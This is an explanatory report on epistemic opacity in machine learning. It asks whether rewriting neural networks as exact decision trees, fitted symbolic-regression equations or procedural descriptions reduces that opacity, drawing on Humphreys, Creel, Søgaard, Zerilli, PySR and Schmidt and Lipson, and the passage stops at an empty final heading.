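# Epistemic opacity in machine learning, and whether writing a model as an equation reduces it

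## What makes a model opaque, and three ways to write it as mathematics

A process is epistemically opaque to the people who rely on it when they do not know the things about it that bear on why its results come out as they do. Philosophers of science developed the idea for computer simulations, such as climate models, and now apply it to machine learning. In machine learning, a program adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Most of the debate concerns neural networks, which consist of simple arithmetical units that pass numbers to one another. No one sets their parameters by hand, and the largest networks have billions of them.

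The gap causes practical problems. A network may classify medical images as cancer or no cancer with high accuracy while responding to non-medical information left in them by mistake. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) uses this case to show that scientists find such errors hard to anticipate because they often cannot translate what the network responds to into meaningful human concepts.

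One proposed remedy for a model's opacity is to translate the model into mathematics, usually a short equation fitted to its behaviour. Scientists are used to reading equations, so perhaps they could read this one. People disagree about whether the translation reduces the opacity or only hides it, partly because they mean different things by "opaque" and "translate".

### Opaque to whom, and when

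Most of the literature starts from a general definition of opaque processes in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t exactly when X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it. In a stronger sense, which Humphreys also defined, a process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. He thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque, because no person or group of people could examine and justify every step of the computation.

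Both notions are relative to a person. The same proof can be opaque to a student and clear to her teacher, and two competent mathematicians can disagree about whether a step is relevant to the justification or too trivial to count. The plain definition also explicitly includes time, since people learn. Time matters even for opacity that looks permanent. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss imagined mathematicians introducing a new class of functions that solve a model only a computer can handle today. They thought this would leave the model's relation to the world unchanged. Humphreys disagreed, arguing that once analytic solutions exist (solutions that someone can write down as formulas), the opacity between the model and its application disappears.

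That reply is an early form of the hope that the right formula will make a model clear. But an analytic solution follows by proof from the model's own equations, whereas most formulas now offered for neural networks come from a search for a good fit.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what counts as an "epistemically relevant element", and that either way of settling it causes trouble. If the elements are a few large pieces of a simulation, a scientist may well know the outcome of each, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, it becomes doubtful that every one is relevant. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek try to repair the definition by calling a computation opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand, but Beisbart finds this too narrow. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that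 humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

Beisbart's version seems more useful for neural networks. Someone could check every multiplication in a small network and still have no idea why it puts two scans in different classes. His version also makes opacity a matter of degree, so an equation could reduce it without removing it.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any of them without the others. For example, an engineer who has a network's weights and an input image can, at least in a smaller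 network, trace the response of every unit through to the final classification. On Creel's account, she still lacks functional transparency, because she knows the algorithm that trained the network but not the one the network learned.

Two further terms separate opacity about the finished network from opacity about its training. A model is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it maps an input to its output. It is *training-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from the training data. The words "in general" matter in both definitions. As Creel points out, being able to follow one easy path through a program, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, does not make the program transparent.

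One condition can hold without the other. A laboratory that logged every update during training could reconstruct how each parameter got its value and still be unable to explain why the network answers as it does. An equation fitted to the finished network is relevant only to inference-opacity, and most of the argument about such equations concerns inference-opacity too. One possible cause of inference-opacity is size. A model can have more parts than a person can hold in mind, and on one view that is enough to make any model opaque. Humphreys, in later work that Ratti reconstructs, instead emphasized how deep networks store what they have learned. He held that they store it implicitly and spread it over many units, so that no single part has content anyone could read off.

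### A neural network is already a formula

Talk of "translating a network into mathematics" can suggest that the network is something other than mathematics. It is not. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units, the units between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function. The output unit takes a weighted sum of the two results:

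$$y = c_1\,\sigma(a_{11}x_1 + a_{12}x_2 + b_1) + c_2\,\sigma(a_{21}x_1 + a_{22}x_2 + b_2) + d$$

That equation is the whole network. It has nine parameters, and anyone who knows them can work out $y$ by hand. More hidden units add terms to the equation, and more layers put one $\sigma$ inside another.

In *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, Makke and Chawla (2023) compare a nested formula of this kind with two others for the electric force $F$ between two particles with charges $q_1$ and $q_2$ at a distance $r$. A plain weighted sum, $F = \theta_0 + \theta_1 q_1 + \theta_2 q_2 + \theta_3 r$, is easy to read but physically wrong. The network's nested formula would fit the data well, but nobody could see from it how distance affects the force. Coulomb's law, $F = k\,q_1q_2/r^2$, is accurate and easy to read, so a physicist can immediately see that doubling the distance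 cuts the force to a quarter.

Makke and Chawla call a model interpretable if someone can trace the relation between its input and output succinctly. They then say that models are interpretable if expressed as equations, which leaves out the requirement of succinctness. A neural network is already an equation, but a long one with no visible pattern, so the question is what a different equation would add.

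### Exact rewriting, fitted equations and descriptions of the procedure

People who speak of translating a network into mathematics may mean any of three operations, and a toy case keeps them apart. Let $\sigma$ be the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero, and choose weights so that

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

**Exact rewriting** puts the network into another form that gives the same output for every input. If $x_1$ is the larger input, the second term is zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$; if $x_2$ is larger, $y = x_2 - x_1$. The network therefore computes $|x_1 - x_2|$, the distance between its inputs. It can also be written as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, with the single question of whether $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$.

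The method works for bigger networks because every ReLU unit is either on or off, and knowing which units are on reduces the rest to a weighted sum. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for turning a ReLU network that picks the highest-scoring option into a decision tree with the same output for every input. According to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), the conversion is exact when the activation function consists of straight pieces, as ReLU does. A curved function must first be approximated by straight pieces, so the tree is also an approximation.

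Rewriting a model exactly loses nothing, but the result may not be any shorter. Twenty units can be on or off in more than a million combinations, though many of these may never occur. The toy network reduces to one short expression only because its two units mirror each other.

**A fitted equation** approximates the network's outputs, and nobody derives it from anything. Suppose a search has squares among its building blocks and no absolute value. It might settle on

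$$y \approx 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

which is the best formula of this shape, by least squares, when the inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. It accounts for 70% of the variance in the network's output. How closely an equation reproduces the network on stated inputs is its *fidelity*, and the network's output minus the equation's output is the *residual*. When the inputs differ by 1, the network gives 1 and the equation 0.75, so the residual is 0.25. When they differ by 10, far outside the range of the fit, the network gives 10 and the equation 75.

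The fitted equation is easy to read, but a reader could learn something false from it. It implies that small differences between the inputs hardly matter, since a difference of 0.1 yields only 0.0075. In the network, the same difference yields the full 0.1. This report uses *hidden opacity* to mean what remains unknown about a network after someone has offered a short equation as an account of it. Some fitted equations are meant to cover only a limited range of inputs. LIME, a tool that Creel discusses, fits a simple linear model to a classifier only in the neighbourhood of one input, as a rationale for that one decision.

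**A mathematical description of the procedure** states how the network gets from input to output. In the toy case, one unit measures by how much $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, the other measures the reverse, and the output adds the two. This is different information from the formula $|x_1 - x_2|$. A second network could have a single hidden unit and a direct connection from the inputs to the output, and compute

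$$y = 2\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 - x_2)$$

It gives the same output as the first network on every input, so both can be rewritten exactly as $|x_1 - x_2|$. The two networks compute this function by different steps, but no amount of input-output data could distinguish them, so evidence about the procedure has to come from the hidden units. A description of the procedure would supply functional transparency, one of the kinds of knowledge Creel distinguishes.

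### How symbolic regression finds an equation

The usual tool for finding a fitted equation is symbolic regression. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a form the user has chosen, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches over the forms, as Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues explain in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025). The user supplies building blocks such as addition, multiplication and cosine, and the program looks for short combinations that fit the data well.

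To handle formulas as objects, the program stores each one as an *expression tree*. For $x_1x_2 - 2x_3$, an example in Makke and Chawla, a minus sign sits at the top. Below it on the left hangs a multiplication sign with $x_1$ and $x_2$ beneath it, and on the right another with 2 and $x_3$. The tree has seven nodes. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes a widely used open-source program, PySR, that takes this count of nodes as its default measure of complexity. Its search borrows from biological evolution:

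1. The program creates populations of small random formulas, by default forty populations of a thousand each. They evolve separately and now and then exchange members.
2. It draws a few formulas at random from one population and compares how well they fit the data. The best of them usually wins this tournament.
3. It copies the winner and changes the copy. A mutation alters one part of the tree, for instance by putting $y$ where $x$ stood. A crossover swaps branches between two trees.
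4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the oldest, and not the worst, helps to keep the search from settling too early on one form.
5. From time to time the program simplifies the formulas by algebra and tunes their constants with a standard numerical method.
6. Throughout, it keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity.

The search simplifies formulas in step 5 only occasionally, because simplifying can remove a formula that is one mutation away from a useful one. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ equals zero, so simplifying would delete it, but a single mutation could turn it into $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$, which might be useful.

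The record from step 6 traces a *trade-off curve* between error and length. PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the program's documentation, contains a small example. It generates 100 data points with five input variables, $x_0$ to $x_4$, and computes the output as $2.5382\cos(x_3) + x_0^2 - 0.5$. The search receives the numbers without the formula and returns six candidates:

| Complexity | Equation (constants rounded) | Error | Score |
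|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.43$ | 42.35 | 0 |
| 3 | $x_0^2$ | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| 5 | $x_0^2 - 0.28$ | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | $x_0^2 + \cos x_3$ | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| 8 | $x_0^2 + 2.46\cos x_3$ | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 10 | $x_0^2 + 2.54\,(\cos x_3 - 0.197)$ | 0.00 | infinite |

The shortest candidate uses none of the inputs. Adding the square of $x_0$ removes most of the error, the constant in the third row barely reduces it further, and the cosine then lowers it in steps. Multiplying out the last row gives the original formula, including its −0.5. Three of the five variables are correctly absent, because they had no influence on the output.

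A person or a rule must still pick one row. *Symbolic regression for precision LHC physics* (2024) describes the rules PySR offers. The score is the drop in the logarithm of the error per added node. Between the first two rows, the error shrinks by a factor of 12.3, whose natural logarithm is 2.51, and dividing by the two added nodes gives a score of 1.26. The rule called "best" picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times that of the most accurate one. Here every rule picks the last row. If the search had stopped at eight nodes, the score alone would have picked $x_0^2$, while "best" would have picked the formula with the cosine, and a reader would have drawn different conclusions about whether $x_3$ matters.

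The example also favors the method because its data contain no noise and come from a short formula, which makes zero error possible. There is no guarantee that a short formula will fit a trained network exactly. Accuracy may keep improving as the equations get longer, with no obvious place to stop, and the choice of equation then depends partly on the user's taste.

*Symbolic distillation* uses the same search, but fits an equation to the outputs of a trained network, or of one part of it, instead of to measurements. Cranmer explains that this is attractive because symbolic regression struggles with many input variables, while neural networks are good at finding simple patterns in such data. The network finds the pattern, and the search writes it as an equation. A low error shows only that the equation agrees with the network, which may itself be wrong about the world.

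Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced a variant for systems that change over time, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), in *Discovering governing equations from data*. SINDy writes each variable's rate of change as a weighted sum of terms from a library that the user fixes beforehand, such as $x$, $x^2$, $xy$ and $\sin x$. It finds all the weights by least squares, sets those below a chosen threshold to zero, refits the rest and repeats until only a few terms remain. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure for beginners in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*.

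In all these methods, the length of the answer depends on choices someone made before the search began. One is the choice of variables. Li and colleagues give the example of a pendulum on video. The equation for its motion has a single sine if written in terms of the angle, but tracking software returns horizontal and vertical positions, so the method would also have to learn the change of coordinates. Another choice is what counts as one unit of complexity. Cranmer lets users set this, arguing that the best definition of "simple" is whatever the user finds most interpretable. The dilogarithm function, for example, is familiar to particle physicists but very strange to people who study fluids.

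### Three questions about any such equation

An equation that rewrites the network exactly matches it by construction, while a fitted equation matches it with some degree of fidelity over a stated range of inputs and leaves a residual that may contain something important. How well the equation matches the network matters most to those who suspect that fitted equations merely hide the opacity.

An equation is *intelligible* to a specialist who can see its qualitative consequences without exact calculation, as a physicist can with Coulomb's law. Anyone who thinks models are opaque because of their size will check intelligibility first, since a short equation has few parts to keep in mind.

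An equation has a *link to theory* when someone can derive it from accepted principles or give it a defined place within a theory. Brunton and colleagues recall the standard historical example. Kepler fitted ellipses to the best planetary data of his time but could not say what produces them. Newton later explained them, and his explanation also covered situations for which nobody had data. Some philosophers distinguish how a network learned from what it learned, and for them, making an equation shorter does not make up for the lack of a theory.

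The answers can differ for the same equation. A large network's decision tree matches the network perfectly, but nobody can follow the tree. The fitted square in the toy case is easy to follow but does not match. An equation is harder to judge when it matches closely and specialists read it with ease, but no theory explains it. Bartlett and colleagues warn that symbolic regression can return expressions that are mathematically correct but physically meaningless, and they think recognising them takes knowledge of the field.

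## The view that size is what makes a model opaque

If a model is opaque because it has too many parts, writing it as an equation with few parts seems the obvious way to make it less opaque. Whether this works depends on whether size is the cause, and people also blame several other features of neural networks. Anders Søgaard tries to separate these possible causes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). He also drew the distinction between inference-opacity and training-opacity, which he thinks have different causes.

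### Five suspects and a test

Søgaard considers five properties that nearly all deep networks share. The last two columns show whether he thinks each property alone is enough to make a model opaque.

| Property | What it means | Inference-opacity | Training-opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | It computes with continuous values, such as 0.37, and not only with yes and no | no | no |
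| Nonlinearity | Its output is not a plain weighted sum of its inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | Its parameters have no defined meaning of their own | no | no |
| Incrementality | It learns from small random batches of data, one after another | no | yes |

Søgaard points out that if opacity has more than one cause, removing one of them from a network will not make the network clear. A book may be hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, and shortening the sentences will not make it easy. He therefore starts with a model that people already find clear, adds one property, and considers whether the model becomes opaque.

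Søgaard starts from two kinds of model. One is a small decision tree, such as a rule that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1 and everything else in class 0. The other is a Naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies each class's starting probability by how often the observed features occur in that class, and picks the class with the larger product. If the two classes are equally likely, and boxes make up 90% of class 1 and 50% of class 0, a box scores 0.45 for class 1 and 0.25 for class 0, so the classifier puts it in class 1. Anyone can do this calculation by hand. The verdicts in the table rest on Søgaard's judgement of what people would find clear, since he ran no experiment with readers.

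To test whether size makes a model opaque, he imagines a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters or more. He expects most machine learning researchers to say that it is still transparent, because each feature contributes separately and a person could go through them one at a time. He replies with the example of film reviews. In a 50-word review, four positive words may outweigh two negative ones, and in a 100-word review, eight may outweigh four. As reviews get longer, there are soon more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term memory. Sometimes a few features are enough to explain the result, but for many problems they are not. He thinks a decision tree with thousands of nested conditions would likewise be too large for a reader to follow. Neither model becomes training-opaque, though, because each parameter of a Naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistic of the training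 data that anyone can recompute.

This reply can be challenged. Someone who understands the million-parameter classifier knows what any one word contributes and can predict the effect of deleting it without thinking about the other words. Whether she can "say why, in general" the classifier gives its outputs depends on whether a general answer has to survey all the contributions together, as Søgaard assumes it does.

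Continuity is easier to rule out as a source of opacity. Small Naive Bayes classifiers compute with continuous values and are still clear. A rule with cut-offs for height and age is also clear, and it uses continuous values without involving probabilities.

The charge of instrumentality is that hidden units have no inherent meaning. Søgaard answers that scientists combine variables all the time. Momentum is velocity times mass, and mass is itself volume times density, so a hidden unit that combines two inputs is not unusual. When a unit combines hundreds of inputs and is hard to understand, he attributes the difficulty to the number of inputs. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the network, because mass has a place in a physical theory and the combination inside a hidden unit usually does not. People who think an equation needs a theory behind it would object to the comparison.

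Søgaard considers incrementality by imagining two identical networks. One reached its parameters through training, and the other got the same parameters by a lucky random draw before any training. They must be equally inference-opaque, so training history doesn't affect inference-opacity. It does greatly affect training-opacity, because even in a network with two parameters, the final values can depend on the order of thousands of examples, and usually nobody records that order. He allows an exception for methods that reach the same result whatever the order of the examples, such as ID5R, an algorithm that builds decision trees one example at a time.

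### Two chained thresholds

Nonlinearity is a more popular suspect. Søgaard compares ReLU to a simple tax system in which a rate applies only above a threshold. An obvious objection is that a person may understand one such function and still be lost in a chain of them. He answers with a chain of two:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}3x+4 & \text{if } x>30\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}4f(x)+3 & \text{if } f(x)>15\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

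If $x$ is 10, neither condition holds and $g$ is 10. If $x$ is 20, $f$ is 20, which is above the second threshold, so $g$ is 83. If $x$ is 40, both conditions hold, so $f$ is 124 and $g$ is 499. In general, $g(x)$ equals $x$ up to 15, $4x+3$ above 15 and up to 30, and $12x+19$ above 30.

Strictly, these are not ReLUs, because $g$ jumps from 15 to 63 at 15, and the output of a ReLU network is continuous. The point still holds, because a reader can replace the chain with three short formulas. Longer chains would be harder, and Søgaard attributes that to their length.

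### The dispute with Zerilli over linearity

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) gives linearity a bigger role. He calls a model *fathomable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once and step through its calculations in reasonable time. It is *intelligible* if a person can inspect it, even if not all at once. (The previous section called an equation intelligible in a different sense.) It is merely *tractable* if it consists of definite computable operations, as every program does.

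According to Zerilli, a very large linear model is intelligible but not fathomable, and it is obscure only because human attention and memory are limited. He classes neural networks as merely tractable. He considers their opacity different in kind, or "in principle", because nobody can disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs.

Søgaard objects with the counterexample of a small Naive Bayes classifier with an added rule, "return *confident* if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and otherwise *not confident*". The rule is nonlinear, so by Zerilli's standard it should be unintelligible, yet anyone can understand it.

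That seems to count against a stronger claim than Zerilli makes. He writes that a model stays intelligible so long as it is linear, which does not imply that every nonlinear model is unintelligible. He lists random forests and boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear, among the intelligible models. But if those models are intelligible, linearity cannot be what separates intelligible models from the rest.

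Søgaard's other, deeper objection is that programs can translate neural networks into decision trees, so if networks are always unintelligible, the equivalent trees should be too. He thinks only size resolves this paradox, since small trees and networks are clear and large ones are not. Zerilli could answer that each condition in a translated tree combines many inputs, whereas an ordinary tree checks one feature at a time. Søgaard would presumably count the number of inputs in a condition as size too. Zerilli's argument for opacity "in principle" is that tracing the interactions is "practically impossible", but that sounds like a limit of human capacity.

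On Zerilli's view, a formula that merely states the network's operations provides only tractability, which the network already has. Søgaard's view, by contrast, is that a formula helps to the extent that it is shorter.

### Are small models ever opaque?

Søgaard considers the objection that he has tested the properties one at a time, while real networks have all five at once. He replies that not all of them do, since some have no nonlinear activation functions and others use parameters with only two possible values. Size, instrumentality and incrementality occur together in every network he considers relevant, but also in other methods, such as online random forests, collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of data. Small online random forests are clear, so instrumentality and incrementality do not produce inference-opacity even in combination. This leaves some combinations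 untested, such as a small model that is continuous, nonlinear and instrumental.

He also replies that he has found no small, inference-opaque model in the literature. From this he draws what he calls a bold empirical hypothesis: "No small models are inference-opaque." He admits he cannot prove that size is the only source of opacity.

The case for short equations depends on the hypothesis that size is what makes a model opaque. Even if size is enough to make a model opaque, a smaller model may still be opaque for other reasons, just as a book on a hard topic can be difficult to understand even when its sentences are short.

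The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has since published some possible counterexamples. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

- For lists of two numbers, the network has 10 parameters. The researchers went through its linear formulas one by one and deduced from the weights that it errs about once in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate.
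- For lists of three, it has 32 parameters, and they think they more or less fully understand it.
- For lists of ten, it has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units compute, mostly maxima over parts of the list, but could not give a full account of the rest.

Whether the 432-parameter network refutes Søgaard depends on what counts as knowing why a model maps inputs to outputs, and on what counts as small. ARC wants to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, which is much harder than explaining in general why it maps inputs to outputs. Nobody can hold 432 numbers in mind, so Søgaard could call this network large. But he names no threshold, and if "small" means "small enough to follow", no model could be a counterexample.

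The number of parameters is also only a rough measure of how much a reader has to follow. The 16 hidden units in ARC's network run ten times, once for each number in the list, so there are many more steps to trace than the parameter count suggests. Søgaard grants that a product of shifted sine waves is harder to grasp than a sum of whole numbers, and that deeper networks involve more interactions, but he still holds that opacity comes only from how many waves or numbers there are. Specialists struggle with some very short equations, which is hard to reconcile with his claim.

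### Why exact rewriting does not help

If size is the problem, rewriting a network exactly helps only when the result is shorter, and it is usually far longer. A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, and one output has 1,201 parameters: 1,000 weights into the hidden layer, 100 constants in that layer, 100 weights into the output, and a final constant.

Each hidden unit switches on or off at a boundary, which with two inputs is a straight line across a plane. Between boundaries, the network reduces to one linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Counting the formulas therefore means counting the regions into which the boundaries cut the space of inputs. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so one of the eight on-off combinations of three units never occurs. Montúfar and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep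 Neural Networks*, give the maximum for $n$ hidden units and $d$ inputs:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}$$

For three units and two inputs, this is $1+3+3=7$. For 100 units and 10 inputs, it is about 19 trillion ($1.94\times10^{13}$) formulas with eleven numbers each, which would take more than 600,000 years to read at one formula a second.

A network reaches this maximum number of regions when its boundaries are in general position, meaning roughly that no two are parallel and no more of them meet at a point than they must. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) says this is essentially what to expect from random boundaries. Training moves the boundaries, so a trained network may have fewer regions. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) cites experiments in which the number of regions in trained networks typically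 grew as the number of ReLU units raised to the power of the number of inputs. Networks for image recognition often have at least 1,000 inputs, so the counts remain enormous.

Even the length of the list would be hard to compute. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the regions is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow.

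A decision tree organises the same formulas into a flowchart. Aytekin (2022), whom Søgaard cites against Zerilli, builds the tree layer by layer in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. Each branching point checks whether one hidden unit is on. The results for one layer determine the weights that the next layer in effect applies to the original inputs, and those weights give the next set of conditions. Each path ends in a linear formula. Aytekin extends the result to networks with any activation function, but a curved one makes the tree infinitely wide even for a single unit.

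He hopes that such trees will help with the opacity of networks, and in a tiny case they do. He trained a network with four hidden units to compute $y=x^2$ on inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 paths, but most of them contradict themselves. If $x$ is below −1.16, for example, it cannot also be above 0.32. Five survive:

| Input | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | $-3.67x-3.22$ |
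| −1.16 to 0.11 | $-1.00x-0.12$ |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | $2.37x-0.50$ |
| 0.32 to 1 | $0.55x+0.09$ |
| above 1 | $3.47x-2.83$ |

Aytekin concludes from the table that the network has not learned the symmetry of the square function, because the pieces to the left and right of zero do not mirror each other. The table also shows that the network returns negative numbers for inputs between about −0.12 and 0.21, although the square of a real number is never negative.

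Yet even here the tree has 14 parameters and the network has 13. For another small network, which separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, the tree has 39 and the network has 15. The gap grows quickly with size, since a first layer of 64 units produces at least $2^{64}$ branches before pruning, which Aytekin calls intractable. Jaakkola and Lee help to explain why in *Locally Constant Networks* (2020). In the networks they construct, $M$ units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ end points, because the branches share parameters that a tree written out in full would have to repeat. ARC's method of going through the linear formulas one by one has the same problem. ARC says that in much deeper networks, such an account would contain far more information than the weights.

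Some researchers nevertheless present the linear formulas as a form of interpretability. Sudjianto and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, re-express a network as a finite set of local linear models, and *SpecXAI* (2023) calls such a network "effectively" interpretable for a specific input. This is partly right, because in the network with 100 hidden units, a person interested in one input needs only one formula with eleven numbers, which a program can find at once. But inference-opacity concerns why the network produces its outputs in general, and the formula may change as soon as the input crosses a boundary. In an analysis of bicycle-sharing data, *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* (2021) found that the coefficients of some variables were positive in some regions and negative in others. It adds that there are sometimes too many regions, and refers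 readers to merging and flattening, two techniques of Sudjianto and colleagues that reduce the number of formulas. The reduced set of formulas no longer describes the network exactly.

### Trading faithfulness for brevity

Søgaard concludes that making a network linear or discrete will not make it transparent unless the result is also small. Ordinary compression leaves networks far too large. Some methods remove 95% of the parameters with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 in a network that started with a million. Saliency maps, which score how much each part of the input mattered to an output, are small enough to grasp, but he cites research that finds them unreliable.

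He compares the problem to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves a lot out, and a half-page summary leaves out more. An account of a network likewise has to balance faithfulness, or what the previous section called fidelity, against brevity, which he calls abstractiveness. He writes the balance as a weighted minimisation:

$$\arg\min_{\theta_a}\;\sum_{i\le n}\ell\left(y_i^{a},\,y_i^{o}\right)+\lambda\,\lVert\theta_a\rVert_0$$

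Here $y_i^{o}$ is the original network's output for the $i$-th of $n$ inputs, and $y_i^{a}$ is the output of the approximation, whose parameters are $\theta_a$. The function $\ell$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. $\lVert\theta_a\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero parameters in the approximation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one.

Symbolic regression involves the same kind of choice, with the nodes of a formula in place of parameters. One can score each of the six candidates in the PySR example by adding $\lambda$ times its number of nodes to its error. The full formula has the lowest total when $\lambda=0.05$, the eight-node version, $x_0^2+2.46\cos x_3$, when $\lambda=0.2$, and $x_0^2$ alone when $\lambda=1$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.5, the constant 4.43 has the lowest total. Søgaard hopes that learning theory, the mathematical study of how well models fit and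 generalise, will now yield provable guarantees of transparency. But the mathematics cannot determine $\lambda$, which he describes as how important model size is "to us".

Counting parameters also works less well for equations than for networks. Søgaard's penalty is zero for any equation with no adjustable parameters, however long it is. Symbolic regression avoids this by counting the nodes in the equation's expression tree.

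A shorter description of a model can be less accurate, as it is for Aytekin's small network. The equation $y=x^2$ is much shorter than the five-piece table and roughly matches the network over the range of its training data. At $x=5$, outside that range, the equation gives 25 and the network about 14.5. At $x=0.11$, inside it, the equation gives 0.01 and the network about −0.23. Someone who had only the equation would know what the network was supposed to compute, but would not suspect that it sometimes returns negative values.

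## The view that a short equation is transparent

Most practitioners of symbolic regression would agree with Søgaard that short models are easier to grasp than long ones, but they usually argue from what a scientist can do with an equation rather than from parameter counts. She can see which variables matter, differentiate it to find how the output responds to each, check how it behaves in extreme cases, and compare it with laws she already knows. Many add that a good equation will stay accurate on inputs unlike the training data, where networks often fail.

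*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) defines interpreting a model as translating the concepts it has learned into a language humans can understand. An equation fitted to a network's outputs translates only the relation between input and output, not the network's procedure. That is often enough for physicists, who use the network to learn about the physical system.

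### What a scientist can do with an equation

Makke and Chawla give an invented example from medicine. Suppose a network predicts the risk of a disease from many facts about a patient, and a program extracts the formula

$$f = x_1\,(1 - e^{-x_2}),$$

where $x_1$ is blood pressure and $x_2$ is age. A reader sees at once that only two of the many facts matter. Makke and Chawla add that the risk increases with blood pressure and decreases with age, but they have misread their own formula. As $x_2$ grows, $e^{-x_2}$ shrinks, so the risk goes up. Differentiating with respect to age gives $x_1e^{-x_2}$, which is positive for every patient.

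So experts can misread even a formula with two variables, but anyone who differentiates it can catch the mistake in one line. A program can also differentiate a network, but only at one input at a time, while the formula's derivative shows the sign for all patients at once. Extreme cases are just as easy to check. If age is in years, the bracket exceeds 0.99 at age five, so age makes almost no difference among adults. A doctor would reject the formula for most diseases without looking at any data.

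Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, built differentiation into the search. They filmed carts on an air track and swinging pendulums, and looked for quantities that stay constant as the objects move, such as energy. But infinitely many expressions stay constant for trivial reasons, such as $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$, which is always 1. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a candidate to predict how the measured variables change relative to one another.

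For example, suppose a cart on a spring has position $x$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $-kx$. Then $v^2 + kx^2$ stays constant. Differentiating that expression implies that $v$ changes by $-kx/v$ for each unit of change in $x$, which can be checked against the film. The expression $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$ is also constant, but its derivatives are all zero, so it gives no prediction to check and is rejected.

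The results depended on the search's input data. Given only the positions of a pendulum, it returned the equation of a circle. Adding velocities produced energy laws, and adding accelerations produced equations of motion. For a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) in fast, chaotic motion, the search returned conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when the motion is so fast that gravity hardly matters. After Schmidt and Lipson added data from slow swings, it found the exact energy law. A physicist can see from the equation why the angular momentum result was only approximate.

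With sine and cosine removed from its building blocks, the search produced $\omega^2 + k_1\theta^2 - k_2\theta^4$ for the single pendulum, where $\omega$ is the angular velocity and $\theta$ is the angle. The terms in $\theta$ come from the start of the series expansion of the cosine. A physicist might recognise them, but the familiar law is harder to see in this form.

To interpret the fitted constants, Schmidt and Lipson also simulated double pendulums with different masses and lengths, refitted the equation to each, and looked for a pattern in the constants. One constant equalled 19.6 divided by the length of the upper arm. Since 19.6 is twice 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared, a constant found by fitting alone could be given a physical meaning. However, they chose each final equation by hand from about ten candidates, and they wrote that people still have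 to justify the equations and explain in words what they mean.

Schmidt and Lipson said their algorithm had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer dispute this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (2012). They prove that the published scoring rule for systems with more than two variables gives every candidate the same score, so Schmidt and Lipson probably used a different rule. The rule that Hillar and Sommer reconstruct would find the reported laws, but only because it encodes a consequence of classical mechanics. This doesn't make the equations harder to read, but it weakens the claim that the laws came from the data alone.

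### Getting forces out of a network

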